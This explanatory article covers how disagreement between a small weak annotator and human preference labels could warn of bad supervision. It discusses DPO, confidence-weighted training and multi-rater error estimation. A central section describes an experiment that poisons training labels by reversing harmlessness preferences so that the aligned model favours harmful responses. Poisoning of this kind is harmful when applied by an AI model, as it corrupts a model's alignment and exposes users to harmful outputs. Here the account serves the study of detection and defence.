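# Disagreement Between a Weak Annotator and Human Labels as a Warning of Bad Supervision

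## What does the disagreement rate measure?

Developers usually finish training a language model with a stage called preference alignment, in which the model learns from comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two candidate responses and a label that marks one response as better. People have traditionally supplied these labels, but human labelling is slow and expensive. To economise, developers can buy a limited number of human labels, train a small language model to imitate them, and use it to label the remaining comparisons for training a larger model.

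The disagreement rate is the share of comparisons on which the small model and the human labellers choose different responses. A team can compute it before training the larger model, so it could serve as an early warning that the labels have gone bad, for instance through poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training labels to push a model towards bad behaviour. Direct evidence for this use is limited to one experiment. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) poisoned labels and saw the rate rise.

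### From human labels to a trained model

Afzali and colleagues adapted their pipeline from *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024). It starts with preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two candidate responses. Both groups relied mainly on HH-RLHF, a public collection of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the dialogues were collected. For the "helpful" half, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For the "harmless" half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

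The team divides the pairs into a labelled set, which keeps its human labels, and an unlabelled pool. Afzali and colleagues usually put 30 percent of the pairs in the labelled set, or about 21,000 of the 70,781 pairs in HH-RLHF. The team then trains the weak annotator on the labelled set. Afzali and colleagues used either OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, or Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 500 million, both tiny by current standards. They replaced the model's last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score for a response to a given prompt.

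A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two such scores into the probability that response A is better than response B:

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent and a gap of three points gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that the responses people chose receive high probabilities. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the annotator gives to the human's choice, so it is 0.05 at 95 percent and 3.0 at 5 percent. A label that contradicts what the annotator has learned so far therefore has a large effect on its training, whether or not the label is right.

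The trained annotator then scores both responses in every pair of the pool and labels the higher-scoring one as better. The same two scores yield its confidence, the gap rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$C = 2\left(\sigma(|s_A - s_B|) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A tie gives 0, a one-point gap gives 0.46 and a three-point gap gives 0.91. Afzali and colleagues mainly propose multiplying each pair's influence on the larger model by this number, so that near-ties have little effect.

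The strong model comes last and is the larger one, with between 1.3 and 14 billion parameters in the experiments. It first learns to reproduce the responses that the annotator chose and then trains on the comparisons, so a bad label can harm both stages of its training.

For the second of these passes the standard choice is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to the labels and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model's own probabilities can play the part of the reward. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y) for the probability under a frozen copy from before preference training. The implicit reward is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), up to a term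 that cancels in any comparison, and β controls how closely training holds the model to the frozen copy. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for a pair with better response y⁺ and worse response y⁻:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of the response labelled better and lowers that of the other. The update is largest when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Swapping the label reverses the update's direction.

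Experimenters mostly judge the result with a gold reward model, a separate pretrained scoring model that stands in for human evaluation. Gold reward accuracy (GRA) is how often it scores the aligned model's response above that of the same model before preference training, so 50 percent means no improvement. For HH-RLHF, Afzali and colleagues used a gold reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which was built with a related division of labour in which human-verified labels guided large-scale labelling by AI. Unlike the disagreement rate, GRA requires a finished strong model.

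### The rate on ten pairs

Take the pairs in the pool for which human labels are available, and call them the audit sample. If it contains n pairs, and aᵢ and hᵢ are the responses that the weak annotator and the human label choose on pair i, the disagreement rate is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq h_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Here are ten invented pairs.

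| Pair | Score of A | Score of B | Annotator chooses | Confidence | Human chose | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | A | 0.76 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | B | 0.46 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A | 0.10 | B | 1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.0 | B | 0.64 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | A | 0.24 | A | 0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | B | 0.20 | A | 1 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 0.0 | A | 0.91 | B | 1 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | A | 0.38 | A | 0 |
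| 9 | −1.2 | −0.9 | B | 0.15 | A | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 2.5 | B | 0.85 | B | 0 |

Four mismatches in ten pairs give D = 40 percent. An annotator that chose at random would have a D of about 50 percent, and one that had learned the labels backwards would have a D close to 100 percent. D gives pair 3, where the annotator barely had a preference, the same weight as pair 7, where it was nearly certain.

Most papers report the annotator's accuracy against human labels, so D is 100 percent minus that figure. The term "accuracy" implies that the human labels are correct, which "disagreement" does not.

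Either way, someone must have labelled the pairs. HH-RLHF comes with a human label on every pair, and Tao and Li made their "unlabelled" portion by ignoring the labels on part of the data. Afzali and colleagues did the same, then used the withheld labels to grade the annotator, so their audit sample could cover the whole pool at no cost. A company that uses a weak annotator because it cannot afford to label its pool has no such labels and must pay people to label a sample.

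A team that computes D after training the weak annotator but before training the strong model can still stop, inspect its labels and start again without losing much compute. Training a weak annotator took Afzali and colleagues 2,450 seconds on average, about 41 minutes, and their largest strong models have roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest annotator. As an example of how much compute the later stage can take, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, needed about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune a 6.7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which takes more compute than DPO. The warning still comes after the team has paid for the labelled set and after any poison in it has shaped the annotator.

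### Ordinary values

The baseline disagreement rate, D, is high. Without any poisoning, annotators that Afzali and colleagues trained with the Bradley-Terry loss matched human labels on about 57 to 69 percent of pairs, so D was roughly 31 to 43 percent. The table converts their accuracies into disagreement rates, and its second column gives the share of the dataset used as the labelled set.

| Weak annotator | Labelled share | D, harmless | D, helpful | D, both halves mixed |
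|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 10% | 37.4% | 38.1% | 43.3% |
| OPT-125M | 30% | 32.8% | 34.7% | 38.1% |
| OPT-125M | 50% | 32.9% | 34.7% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | 36.5% | 36.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 33.4% | 34.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 32.9% | 32.8% | – |

Increasing the annotator's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters lowers D by about four points on each half of HH-RLHF, but only from 39.3 to 37.1 percent on TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Increasing the labeled share of the data from 10 to 30 percent lowers D by three to five points, while going from 30 to 50 percent has almost no effect.

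Other work finds similarly slow gains. For reward models on TL;DR, Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the labels and 1.8 with each doubling of model size. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that the benefit of extra data depends on the dataset.

The way the annotator learns matters more than its size. Tao and Li trained theirs with DPO and compared the implicit rewards of the two responses instead of adding a scoring layer. Their OPT-125M matched 60.6 percent of the human labels on HH-RLHF, so D was 39.4 percent. When Afzali and colleagues applied the same method to the same model, it matched 52.1 percent, close to chance, and D was 47.9 percent. The two groups filtered the data differently and used different training settings, which may explain the gap. Still,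 a difference of more than eight points with the same method is a good reason not to take a baseline from a paper.

The baseline varies even within the work of Afzali and colleagues. They give two sets of figures for OPT-125M trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on 30 percent of the labels, and the two sets differ by one to two points. For example, D on the harmless half is 30.9 percent in one and 32.8 percent in the other.

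Newer annotators disagree with human labels somewhat less often, but the rate depends mostly on the dataset. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B on half of each of several datasets and tested them on held-out pairs. Their accuracies imply a D of 28 to 31 percent on the two halves of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 24 to 26 percent on HelpSteer3, and 12 to 14 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the choice is between a safer and a less safe response. The number of training labels does not explain this order, since the HelpSteer3 annotators learned from 8,854 labels and still disagreed with their human labellers less than the annotators for Anthropic's helpful data, which learned from 57,698. A much bigger annotator would not have changed the rates much either, because 8-billion-parameter models trained directly on human labels scored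 only 0.1 to 5 points higher. A D of 30 percent would therefore be unremarkable on HH-RLHF but alarming on PKU-SafeRLHF.

All these figures assume that the labelled set and the audit sample come from the same source. When they don't, D can rise even if every label is correct. The Llama annotator that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 disagreed with 26 percent of the labels in that dataset and 47 percent of the labels in Anthropic's helpful data. In a more extreme case, Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. That corresponds to a D well above 50 percent, caused by two sets of labellers following different instructions.

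### Other disagreements with similar numbers

Disagreement among humans is the easiest quantity to confuse with D, because on HH-RLHF the two are about the same size. Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63 percent of roughly 320 pairs, so they disagreed on about 37 percent. Agreement was higher on summaries in the project of Stiennon and colleagues, which trained and monitored its labellers closely. Labellers there agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. These figures measure how consistent the human labels are and involve no weak annotator. They help explain why D stays high, since a model can hardly match labels that a second person would often have reversed.

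Agreement with an AI judge differs from agreement with humans. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a crude rule, always preferring the response from the larger of two models, matched the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 80.5 percent of pairs. The same paper cites an estimate that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, agrees with human annotators only about 65 percent of the time. The two figures come from different data, but they show that close agreement with an AI judge need not imply close agreement with people. UltraFeedback, which often appears beside HH-RLHF in this literature, takes its labels from GPT-4, so an annotator's error rate on it measures disagreement with GPT-4 rather than with humans.

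Finally, misfit is disagreement between the strong model and the weak annotator that supervised it. Measuring it requires no human labels but is only possible after the strong model has been trained.

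## What happened to the rate when training labels were poisoned?

D rose as more training labels were poisoned. This is the main result of an experiment that takes up about a page in an appendix to Afzali and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper. The weak annotator, Qwen2.5-0.5B, labelled pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, a strong model fourteen times its size. In the experiment's scenario, a developer wants a helpful model and an attacker wants to make it harmful.

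### The poisoned labelled set

The labelled set combined helpfulness pairs, which kept their human labels, with poisoned harmlessness pairs, whose labels were reversed so that the more harmful response counted as the better one. The reversed labels all pushed the annotator in the same direction, whereas random mistakes would have partly cancelled out.

The unlabelled pool held other helpfulness pairs and a random 30 percent of the harmlessness pairs available for it. No pair appeared in both the labelled set and the pool. The poisoned annotator labelled the pool, and the strong model trained on those labels. The audit sample was the harmlessness part of the pool, where the human labels were intact. Afzali and colleagues report results for poisoning ratios of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. They do not define the ratio, but it is presumably the share of reversed pairs in the labelled set.

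By this description, the labelled set contained no correct harmlessness labels. The annotator could learn about harmful requests only from the poisoned labels and the helpfulness pairs. What it learned from the helpfulness pairs was probably bad too, since the helpfulness models of Bai and colleagues did so badly on harmlessness. An annotator with no poisoned labels in its labelled set might therefore have disagreed with humans on half or more of the audit sample.

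The missing labels probably also made D more sensitive to poison than usual. Suppose a labelled set is split evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and an attacker reverses harmlessness labels amounting to 5 percent of the set. Nine in ten harmlessness labels would still be correct and would outweigh the reversed ones, but the experiment had no correct harmlessness labels to do this.

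### The rise in disagreement

Afzali and colleagues trained three annotators from different random seeds at each poisoned ratio and plotted the mean and standard deviation of D. In the text, they describe only the direction of the change, reporting that the annotator increasingly favoured harmful responses as the poisoned ratio rose.

On this audit sample, that is the same as a rise in D. The human label always marks the less harmful response as better, so every mismatch is a pair on which the annotator chose the more harmful one. D therefore directly measured how far the attack had succeeded with the annotator, so a rise after a successful attack is unsurprising.

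Sampling error matters little here. If the pool had its usual size (70 percent of the 35,908 harmlessness pairs), the audit sample held about 7,500 pairs, enough to estimate D to within about 1.1 percentage points. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. The caption mentions repeated runs only for the poisoned conditions, so the unpoisoned reference point seems to rest on a single annotator.

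The experimenters also knew that the poisoned labels were among the harmlessness pairs, so they could compute D on those pairs alone. In a pool with the usual proportions, harmlessness pairs would make up just under a quarter of the total, so a ten-point rise in D among them would raise the overall rate by only about 2.4 points. A team that does not know which topic an attacker has chosen would have to compute D separately for many topics to see the full rise.

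### Weighting by confidence

The experiment also compared two ways of training the strong model on the annotator's labels. One of them was the method that the paper mainly proposes, confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO). When the strong model trains, Afzali and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the annotator's confidence in its label:

$$L_{\text{CW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i L_i$$

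Here N is the number of pairs in the pool, Cᵢ is the confidence on pair i, and Lᵢ is an ordinary preference loss, such as the DPO loss. A pair with a confidence of 0.1 contributes a ninth as much to an update as an otherwise identical pair with a confidence of 0.9, and a tie contributes nothing.

Weighting pairs by confidence worked better than the simpler policy of keeping the most confident pairs and discarding the rest. Averaged over six unpoisoned comparisons on HH-RLHF data, weighting gave a GRA of 72.3 percent, against 68.5 percent for keeping the top 30 percent of pairs and 67.5 percent for keeping the top 40 percent. The weighting formula also mattered. With the model pair from the poisoning experiment, the chosen formula averaged 72.7 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for a version that gave ties half weight.

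The method also works with other losses than DPO. Afzali and colleagues tried it with identity preference optimization, which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses to prevent overfitting, and with robust DPO, which corrects for an assumed rate of reversed labels. Across the three losses and two families of models, average GRA on unpoisoned data was 0.8 to 7.2 points higher than with an unweighted weak annotator. (The paper's headline comparison is with human labels.)

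### The damage to the strong model

More poison meant a lower GRA on harmlessness prompts, with or without weighting.

| Poisoning ratio | GRA with confidence weighting | GRA without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.3% | 70.1% | −0.8 |
| 10% | 67.1% | 66.0% | +1.1 |
| 15% | 65.7% | 64.7% | +1.0 |
| 20% | 65.1% | 62.2% | +2.9 |

Between 5 and 20 percent poison, the weighted model lost 4.2 points and the unweighted one 7.9.

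Afzali and colleagues write that the strong model's behavior became increasingly harmful, but GRA supports a narrower claim. Even at 20 percent poison, GRA stayed above 60 percent, so by this measure preference training still improved the model, though by less. However, GRA could understate the damage if the strong model first learned to imitate responses that the poisoned annotator had chosen. That stage may already have made the model worse, and GRA would then compare the finished model with a damaged one.

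The table has no unpoisoned row, so it cannot show how much poisoning the first 5 percent of labels lowered GRA. Results from elsewhere in the paper cannot replace that row, because GRA varies too much between set-ups. In the imbalance experiment in the same appendix, the annotator trained on an even, unpoisoned mix, and the same two models then scored 60.5 percent on harmlessness with weighting and 57.1 percent without it. Both figures are lower than every result in the poisoned table.

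The harmlessness test set has 1,927 prompts. If all of them were used, each GRA figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the difference between two figures, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The drop in GRA from 5 to 20 percent poison is much larger than that without weighting and fairly clear with it. The benefit of weighting is less certain. The differences between the weighted and unweighted figures are smaller than one standard error at 5, 10 and 15 percent poison, and the 2.9-point difference at 20 percent is just under two. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and the table gives only one figure per method and ratio.

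The weighted and unweighted pipelines also differ in how they train the annotator. The unweighted baseline, modelled on Tao and Li's pipeline, uses DPO, while the weighted pipeline uses the Bradley-Terry loss. On unpoisoned harmlessness pairs, Qwen2.5-0.5B matched 65.3 percent of human labels when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and 57.1 percent when trained with the baseline's method. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the different annotator rather than the weights. Separating the two effects would require running the same poisoned annotator with and without weights.

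### Why weighting might soften the damage

Weighting helps if the annotator is less confident when it is wrong. In the ten invented pairs used earlier to illustrate D, the four mismatches are 40 percent of the pairs but have only 29 percent of the total confidence weight (1.36 of 4.69). Two-thirds of the mismatches' weight comes from pair 7, where the annotator was nearly certain.

Poison might keep confidence low on the affected pairs by contradicting other labels. Suppose correct labels would teach an annotator to give response A a probability p, and a random share ε of them is then reversed. With enough data, the Bradley-Terry loss leads it to the average of the two kinds of label:

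$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$$

Confidence equals 2p − 1 when A is the favoured response, so reversing a fraction ε of the labels multiplies confidence by 1 − 2ε. Reversing a fifth of the labels lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.54. The annotator still chooses A, so D against correct labels does not change.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, observed much the same in practice. Wu trained scoring models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after reversing random shares of the labels. Accuracy on intact test labels fell by only 0.9 points with 10 percent of the training labels reversed and by 2.5 points with 20 percent. The average score gap in favour of the correct response shrank much faster, halving in the smaller model when about 16 percent of the labels were reversed. Confident wrong answers did not become more common even when half the labels were reversed,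 because the model had become less confident overall.

That is encouraging for weighting, but the poisoning experiment differs from Wu's. It had no correct harmlessness labels to contradict the reversed ones, and the helpfulness labels may well have had the same effect as the reversed labels, so the annotator could have become confidently wrong. Afzali and colleagues do not report the annotator's confidence on the pairs it got wrong under poisoning, which would show whether this happened.

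A toy calculation shows when weighting would still help. Suppose a sound annotator would score the harmless response higher by a margin spread evenly between 0 and 3 points, and the poison adds a fixed bonus to every harmful response. A bonus of 0.5 reverses only the closest pairs. The annotator is then wrong on 17 percent of pairs, but these carry only 5 percent of the weight because it prefers the wrong response by at most half a point. A bonus of 2 makes it wrong on 67 percent of pairs, which carry 78 percent of the weight. Under these assumptions, weighting softens a mild attack and makes a severe one worse. The turning point is a D of 50 percent, and D on the harmlessness pairs may already have been near that level before any poisoning.

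Where the errors fall also mattered in experiments with other kinds of label error. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, discarded low-confidence pairs before training. This improved the aligned model when errors fell mainly on close calls, even at a cut-off that removed more than half the data. It did not help when they reversed labels at random, because random reversals hit clear pairs as often as close ones. Their confidence scores came from the gold reward model, a much better guide than a poisoned annotator. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), weights learned during training separated intact from reversed pairs at most error rates, but hardly at all on the HH data with 40 percent of the labels reversed.

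Weighting also reduces the influence of close pairs with correct labels. This might explain why it did not help at 5 percent poison, since there may be little damage to prevent when poison is scarce. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which analyses a related weighting method, recommends a cautiously chosen minimum weight, so that moderately uncertain pairs still contribute while mislabelled hard ones count for little. CW-PO has no such minimum. But the difference was only 0.8 points, so it may need no explanation.

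### From a rising rate to an alarm

Using D as an alarm requires a threshold, which Afzali and colleagues did not propose. Setting one would require knowing how much D varies among annotators trained on sound labels. Their unpoisoned figures vary by one to two points between tables, so a threshold set at a rise of that size would often produce false alarms. They did not measure how often any given threshold would raise a false alarm or miss an attack. They also did not compare D with other signals available at the same stage, such as a drop in the annotator's confidence or a direct recheck of some of the training labels.

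The evidence also covers one pair of models from the same family and one kind of poison, aimed at a topic on which the annotator had no correct labels. An attack on a topic with plenty of correct labels could give quite different results. Wu's random reversals, for example, would have raised D by less than a point at 10 percent.

Even within this set-up, the results do not show that D predicts how well the strong model performs. The experimenters controlled the poisoning ratio, and both D and GRA changed with it. Any two quantities that rise or fall steadily with the ratio will correlate across the four settings, even if neither is informative about the other. The number of reversed labels would have predicted GRA just as well. If D rises for another reason, such as audit labelers having different instructions, the experiment gives no reason to expect a worse strong model.

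A better test would hold the poisoning ratio fixed. Each ratio already had three annotators, trained from different seeds and presumably with slightly different disagreement rates. Training a strong model on each annotator's labels would show whether the annotator with the higher D also produces the worse model, but distinguishing a real link from chance would require many more than three annotators per ratio.

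## What can the rate prove about who is wrong?

D shows how often at least one of the annotator and the human label must be wrong, but not which one. This hardly mattered in the poisoning experiment, because Afzali and colleagues knew that the human labels in the audit sample were intact and could attribute any rise in D to the annotator. A team that suspects its own labels cannot assume they are intact. Most of what follows is algebra that applies to any two raters choosing between two options, and the example numbers are invented.

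### What a mismatch consists of

Suppose for now that each pair of responses has one correct choice. The weak annotator and the human then choose the same response if both are right, and also if both are wrong, since there is only one wrong choice. So when they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong.

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator right** | agree | disagree |
| **Annotator wrong** | disagree | agree |

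Write e_w for the annotator's error rate, e_h for the human error rate and b for the share of pairs on which both are wrong. The annotator alone is wrong on e_w − b of the pairs and the human alone on e_h − b, so

$$D = e_w + e_h - 2b$$

Each shared error counts twice because it removes two mismatches, one that the annotator's error would have caused and one that the human's would have. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) derived the same identity in terms of agreement (1 − D) in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*.

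If the two raters' errors are independent, b is the product of their error rates:

$$D = e_w + e_h - 2e_w e_h$$

Even then, the disagreement rate D cannot determine both the human labellers' error rate and the annotator's. A D of 37 percent, which is ordinary for HH-RLHF, is consistent with labellers who are wrong on 5 percent of pairs and an annotator that is wrong on 36 percent. It is equally consistent with labellers who are wrong on 30 percent and an annotator that is wrong on 17.5 percent. In the second case, the annotator's labels are more accurate, and replacing them with human labels would make the training data worse.

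A rise in D is just as ambiguous, because the formula treats the two raters alike. It could mean that the annotator is making more errors or that the people labelling the audit sample are. Human errors also make D less sensitive to the annotator's errors. When the human error rate is 5 percent, a ten-point rise in the annotator's error rate raises D by nine points, but when the human error rate is 30 percent, the same rise adds only four.

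### Limits that hold without independence

Some conclusions survive without any assumption about how the errors overlap. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, describe the disagreement between two classifiers as a kind of distance. On that view an error rate is the distance between a rater and the correct answers, and the annotator, the human and the correct answers form a triangle. No side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together, so

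$$|e_w - e_h| \le D \le e_w + e_h$$

The same limits follow from the possible size of b. The rate of shared errors can be zero if the two error rates add up to no more than 100 percent, and it can't exceed the error rate of the more accurate rater. When D is 37 percent, these limits imply the following for the annotator.

| Human error rate | Annotator's error rate if errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
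|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.6% | 32% | 42% |
| 15% | 31.4% | 22% | 52% |
| 24.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 61.5% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 7% | 67% |

The annotator's error rate is at the bottom of its possible range when the annotator and the humans never make the same mistake, and at the top when the annotator repeats every human error and adds others. The range is twice as wide as the human error rate, as long as that rate is below the disagreement rate D. A team with good evidence that its audit labels are nearly perfect can therefore use D as an estimate of the annotator's error rate, accurate to within a few points.

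Without such evidence, a D of 37 percent proves only that the two error rates add up to at least 37 percent, so at least one is 18.5 percent or more. Either the annotator or the labellers could still be flawless. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of logic to build an alarm for AI judges, in which disagreement proves that there is an error but not whose it is.

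### Adding a third rater

Medical statisticians faced the same problem decades earlier, since doctors often disagree about patients whose true condition nobody can check. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The method starts by guessing each patient's true state and estimating how often each doctor's ratings differ from those guesses. It uses these error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to reliable doctors, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

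Walter and Irwig's 1988 review, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compares the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the unknowns are the prevalence of the disease and each rater's false-positive and false-negative rates. Two raters give five unknowns but only three frequencies. Three raters give seven of each, so estimating all the unknowns takes at least three raters unless outside information fixes some of the values.

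Preference pairs allow a simpler calculation, because which response is called A is arbitrary. Add a third rater, g, who labels the same audit sample, and assume that the errors of all three are independent and symmetric, meaning equally likely whichever response is better. The formula for D under independence then rearranges into a product:

$$1 - 2D_{wh} = (1-2e_w)(1-2e_h)$$

The other two pairings give equations of the same form. Multiplying the two that involve the annotator and dividing by the one that does not leaves only e_w:

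$$(1-2e_w)^2 = \frac{(1-2D_{wh})(1-2D_{wg})}{1-2D_{hg}}$$

Suppose the annotator and the human disagree on 37 percent of pairs, the annotator and the third rater on 30 percent, and the human and the third rater on 25 percent. The right-hand side is 0.26 × 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.208. Its square root is 0.456, so the annotator's error rate is (1 − 0.456)/2, or about 27 percent. Swapping the roles gives about 21 percent for the human and 6 percent for the third rater. By this calculation, the annotator's and the human's labels are both poor, and the annotator's are somewhat worse.

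Platanios and colleagues published this solution in terms of agreement rates. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) used a similar product structure to estimate the accuracies of many classifiers at once.

The estimates are noisier than D itself. With 500 pairs in the audit sample, each error rate in this example has a standard error of about three points, and the six-point gap between annotator and human is less than two standard errors. The noise grows as disagreement approaches 50 percent, because the calculation then divides by numbers close to zero.

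Squaring also loses information, so the three disagreement rates fit error rates of 73, 79 and 94 percent just as well. Raters who are all usually wrong agree with each other as often as raters who are all usually right. Platanios and colleagues exclude that solution by assuming that every rater does better than chance. A badly poisoned annotator might do worse than chance, but it is enough to assume that the human and the third rater do better, because the annotator would then disagree with both of them on more than half of the pairs.

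In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) accepts the agreement identity but rejects the solution of Platanios and colleagues for independent raters because it factorises terms that do not factorise. The problem arises when errors are not symmetric, so that raters are independent once the correct answer is known but make more errors on one answer than on the other. For example, two doctors who both miss many sick patients but rarely misdiagnose healthy ones will both be wrong more often than the product of their overall error rates implies.

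With preference pairs, a team can largely remove this problem by shuffling the responses separately for each rater, so that raters who tend to favour the first response don't all favour the same one. The annotator needs no shuffling if it scores each response on its own, as the one in the poisoning experiment does.

### When raters make the same mistakes

Shuffling does not prevent raters from being fooled by the same responses. Suppose the annotator is wrong on 30 percent of pairs, the human on 25 percent and a third rater on 10 percent. The third rater's errors are independent of the others', but the annotator and the human are both wrong on 15 percent of pairs, twice the 7.5 percent expected if their errors were independent. The disagreement rates are then 25 percent between annotator and human, 34 percent between annotator and third rater, and 30 percent between human and third rater.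 From these rates, the three-rater formula gives the following estimates.

| Rater | True error rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak annotator | 30% | 18% |
| Human | 25% | 10% |
| Third rater | 10% | 25% |

These figures make the human look more reliable than the third rater, when the reverse is true. A team that trusted them would keep the bad labels and dismiss the only rater who could have exposed the errors. D alone is also misleading here because, at 25 percent, it is lower than the annotator's true error rate. This happens whenever the annotator repeats more than half of the human errors.

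Walter and Irwig give a real case with the same ambiguity. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. If their errors were independent, two of them missed about a quarter of the true cases, while the third missed 36 percent and had about three times the others' rate of false positives. The third may have been less skilled. But Walter and Irwig note that he may have used different diagnostic criteria, or that the other two may have shared errors, since clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients.

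A weak annotator is less independent of the human labellers than similarly trained colleagues are of each other, because it learned the task from the labellers' own labels. Scattered mistakes in those labels mostly cancel out, but the annotator learns the mistakes that most labellers make on the same kind of pair.

Suppose labellers are wrong 10 percent of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and 80 percent of the time on the rest, perhaps because in those pairs the false answer sounds confident and the true one hesitant. Overall, they are wrong on 24 percent of pairs. An annotator that perfectly learned the majority choice for each kind of pair would be wrong on every pair of the second kind, which is 20 percent of the total. Both would be wrong on 16 percent of pairs, more than three times the 4.8 percent expected if their errors were independent. D would be 12 percent, compared with 34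 percent under independence. Real annotators also make mistakes of their own, so the overlap would be less complete.

This can happen even if different people provide the audit labels, because people recruited in the same way and given the same instructions may well be misled by the same responses. Except in their experiments with skewed and poisoned data, Afzali and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the labelled set reflects the intended preferences without systematic bias.

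Errors can also coincide because some pairs are harder than others. Say three raters never influence one another, and each is wrong on 5 percent of easy pairs and 45 percent of hard ones. If half the pairs are hard, each rater's true error rate is 25 percent. But any two raters disagree on only 29.5 percent of pairs, so the formula estimates all three error rates at 18 percent. Positive correlation tends to make the group as a whole look more accurate than it is, although it can make an individual rater look much less accurate, as the swapped estimates showed.

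### Choosing a rater who errs differently

The obvious cheap third rater is a large language model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much correlation matters. In the notation used here, with ρ for the correlation between the two raters' errors, it is

$$b = e_w e_h + \rho\sqrt{e_w(1-e_w)\,e_h(1-e_h)}$$

For error rates of 30 and 25 percent, each additional 0.1 of correlation between the errors lowers the disagreement rate D by about four percentage points. The swapped estimates needed a correlation of 0.38.

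Correlations of that size are common among language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using items that had each been labelled by 100 people. When the majority human label was treated as correct, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and to about 2.0 on a preference task. Shared difficulty on items that divide people explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

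Picking a model from another developer reduces shared errors only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one of their two methods, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other method, that share rose slightly. Picking a more accurate model doesn't solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

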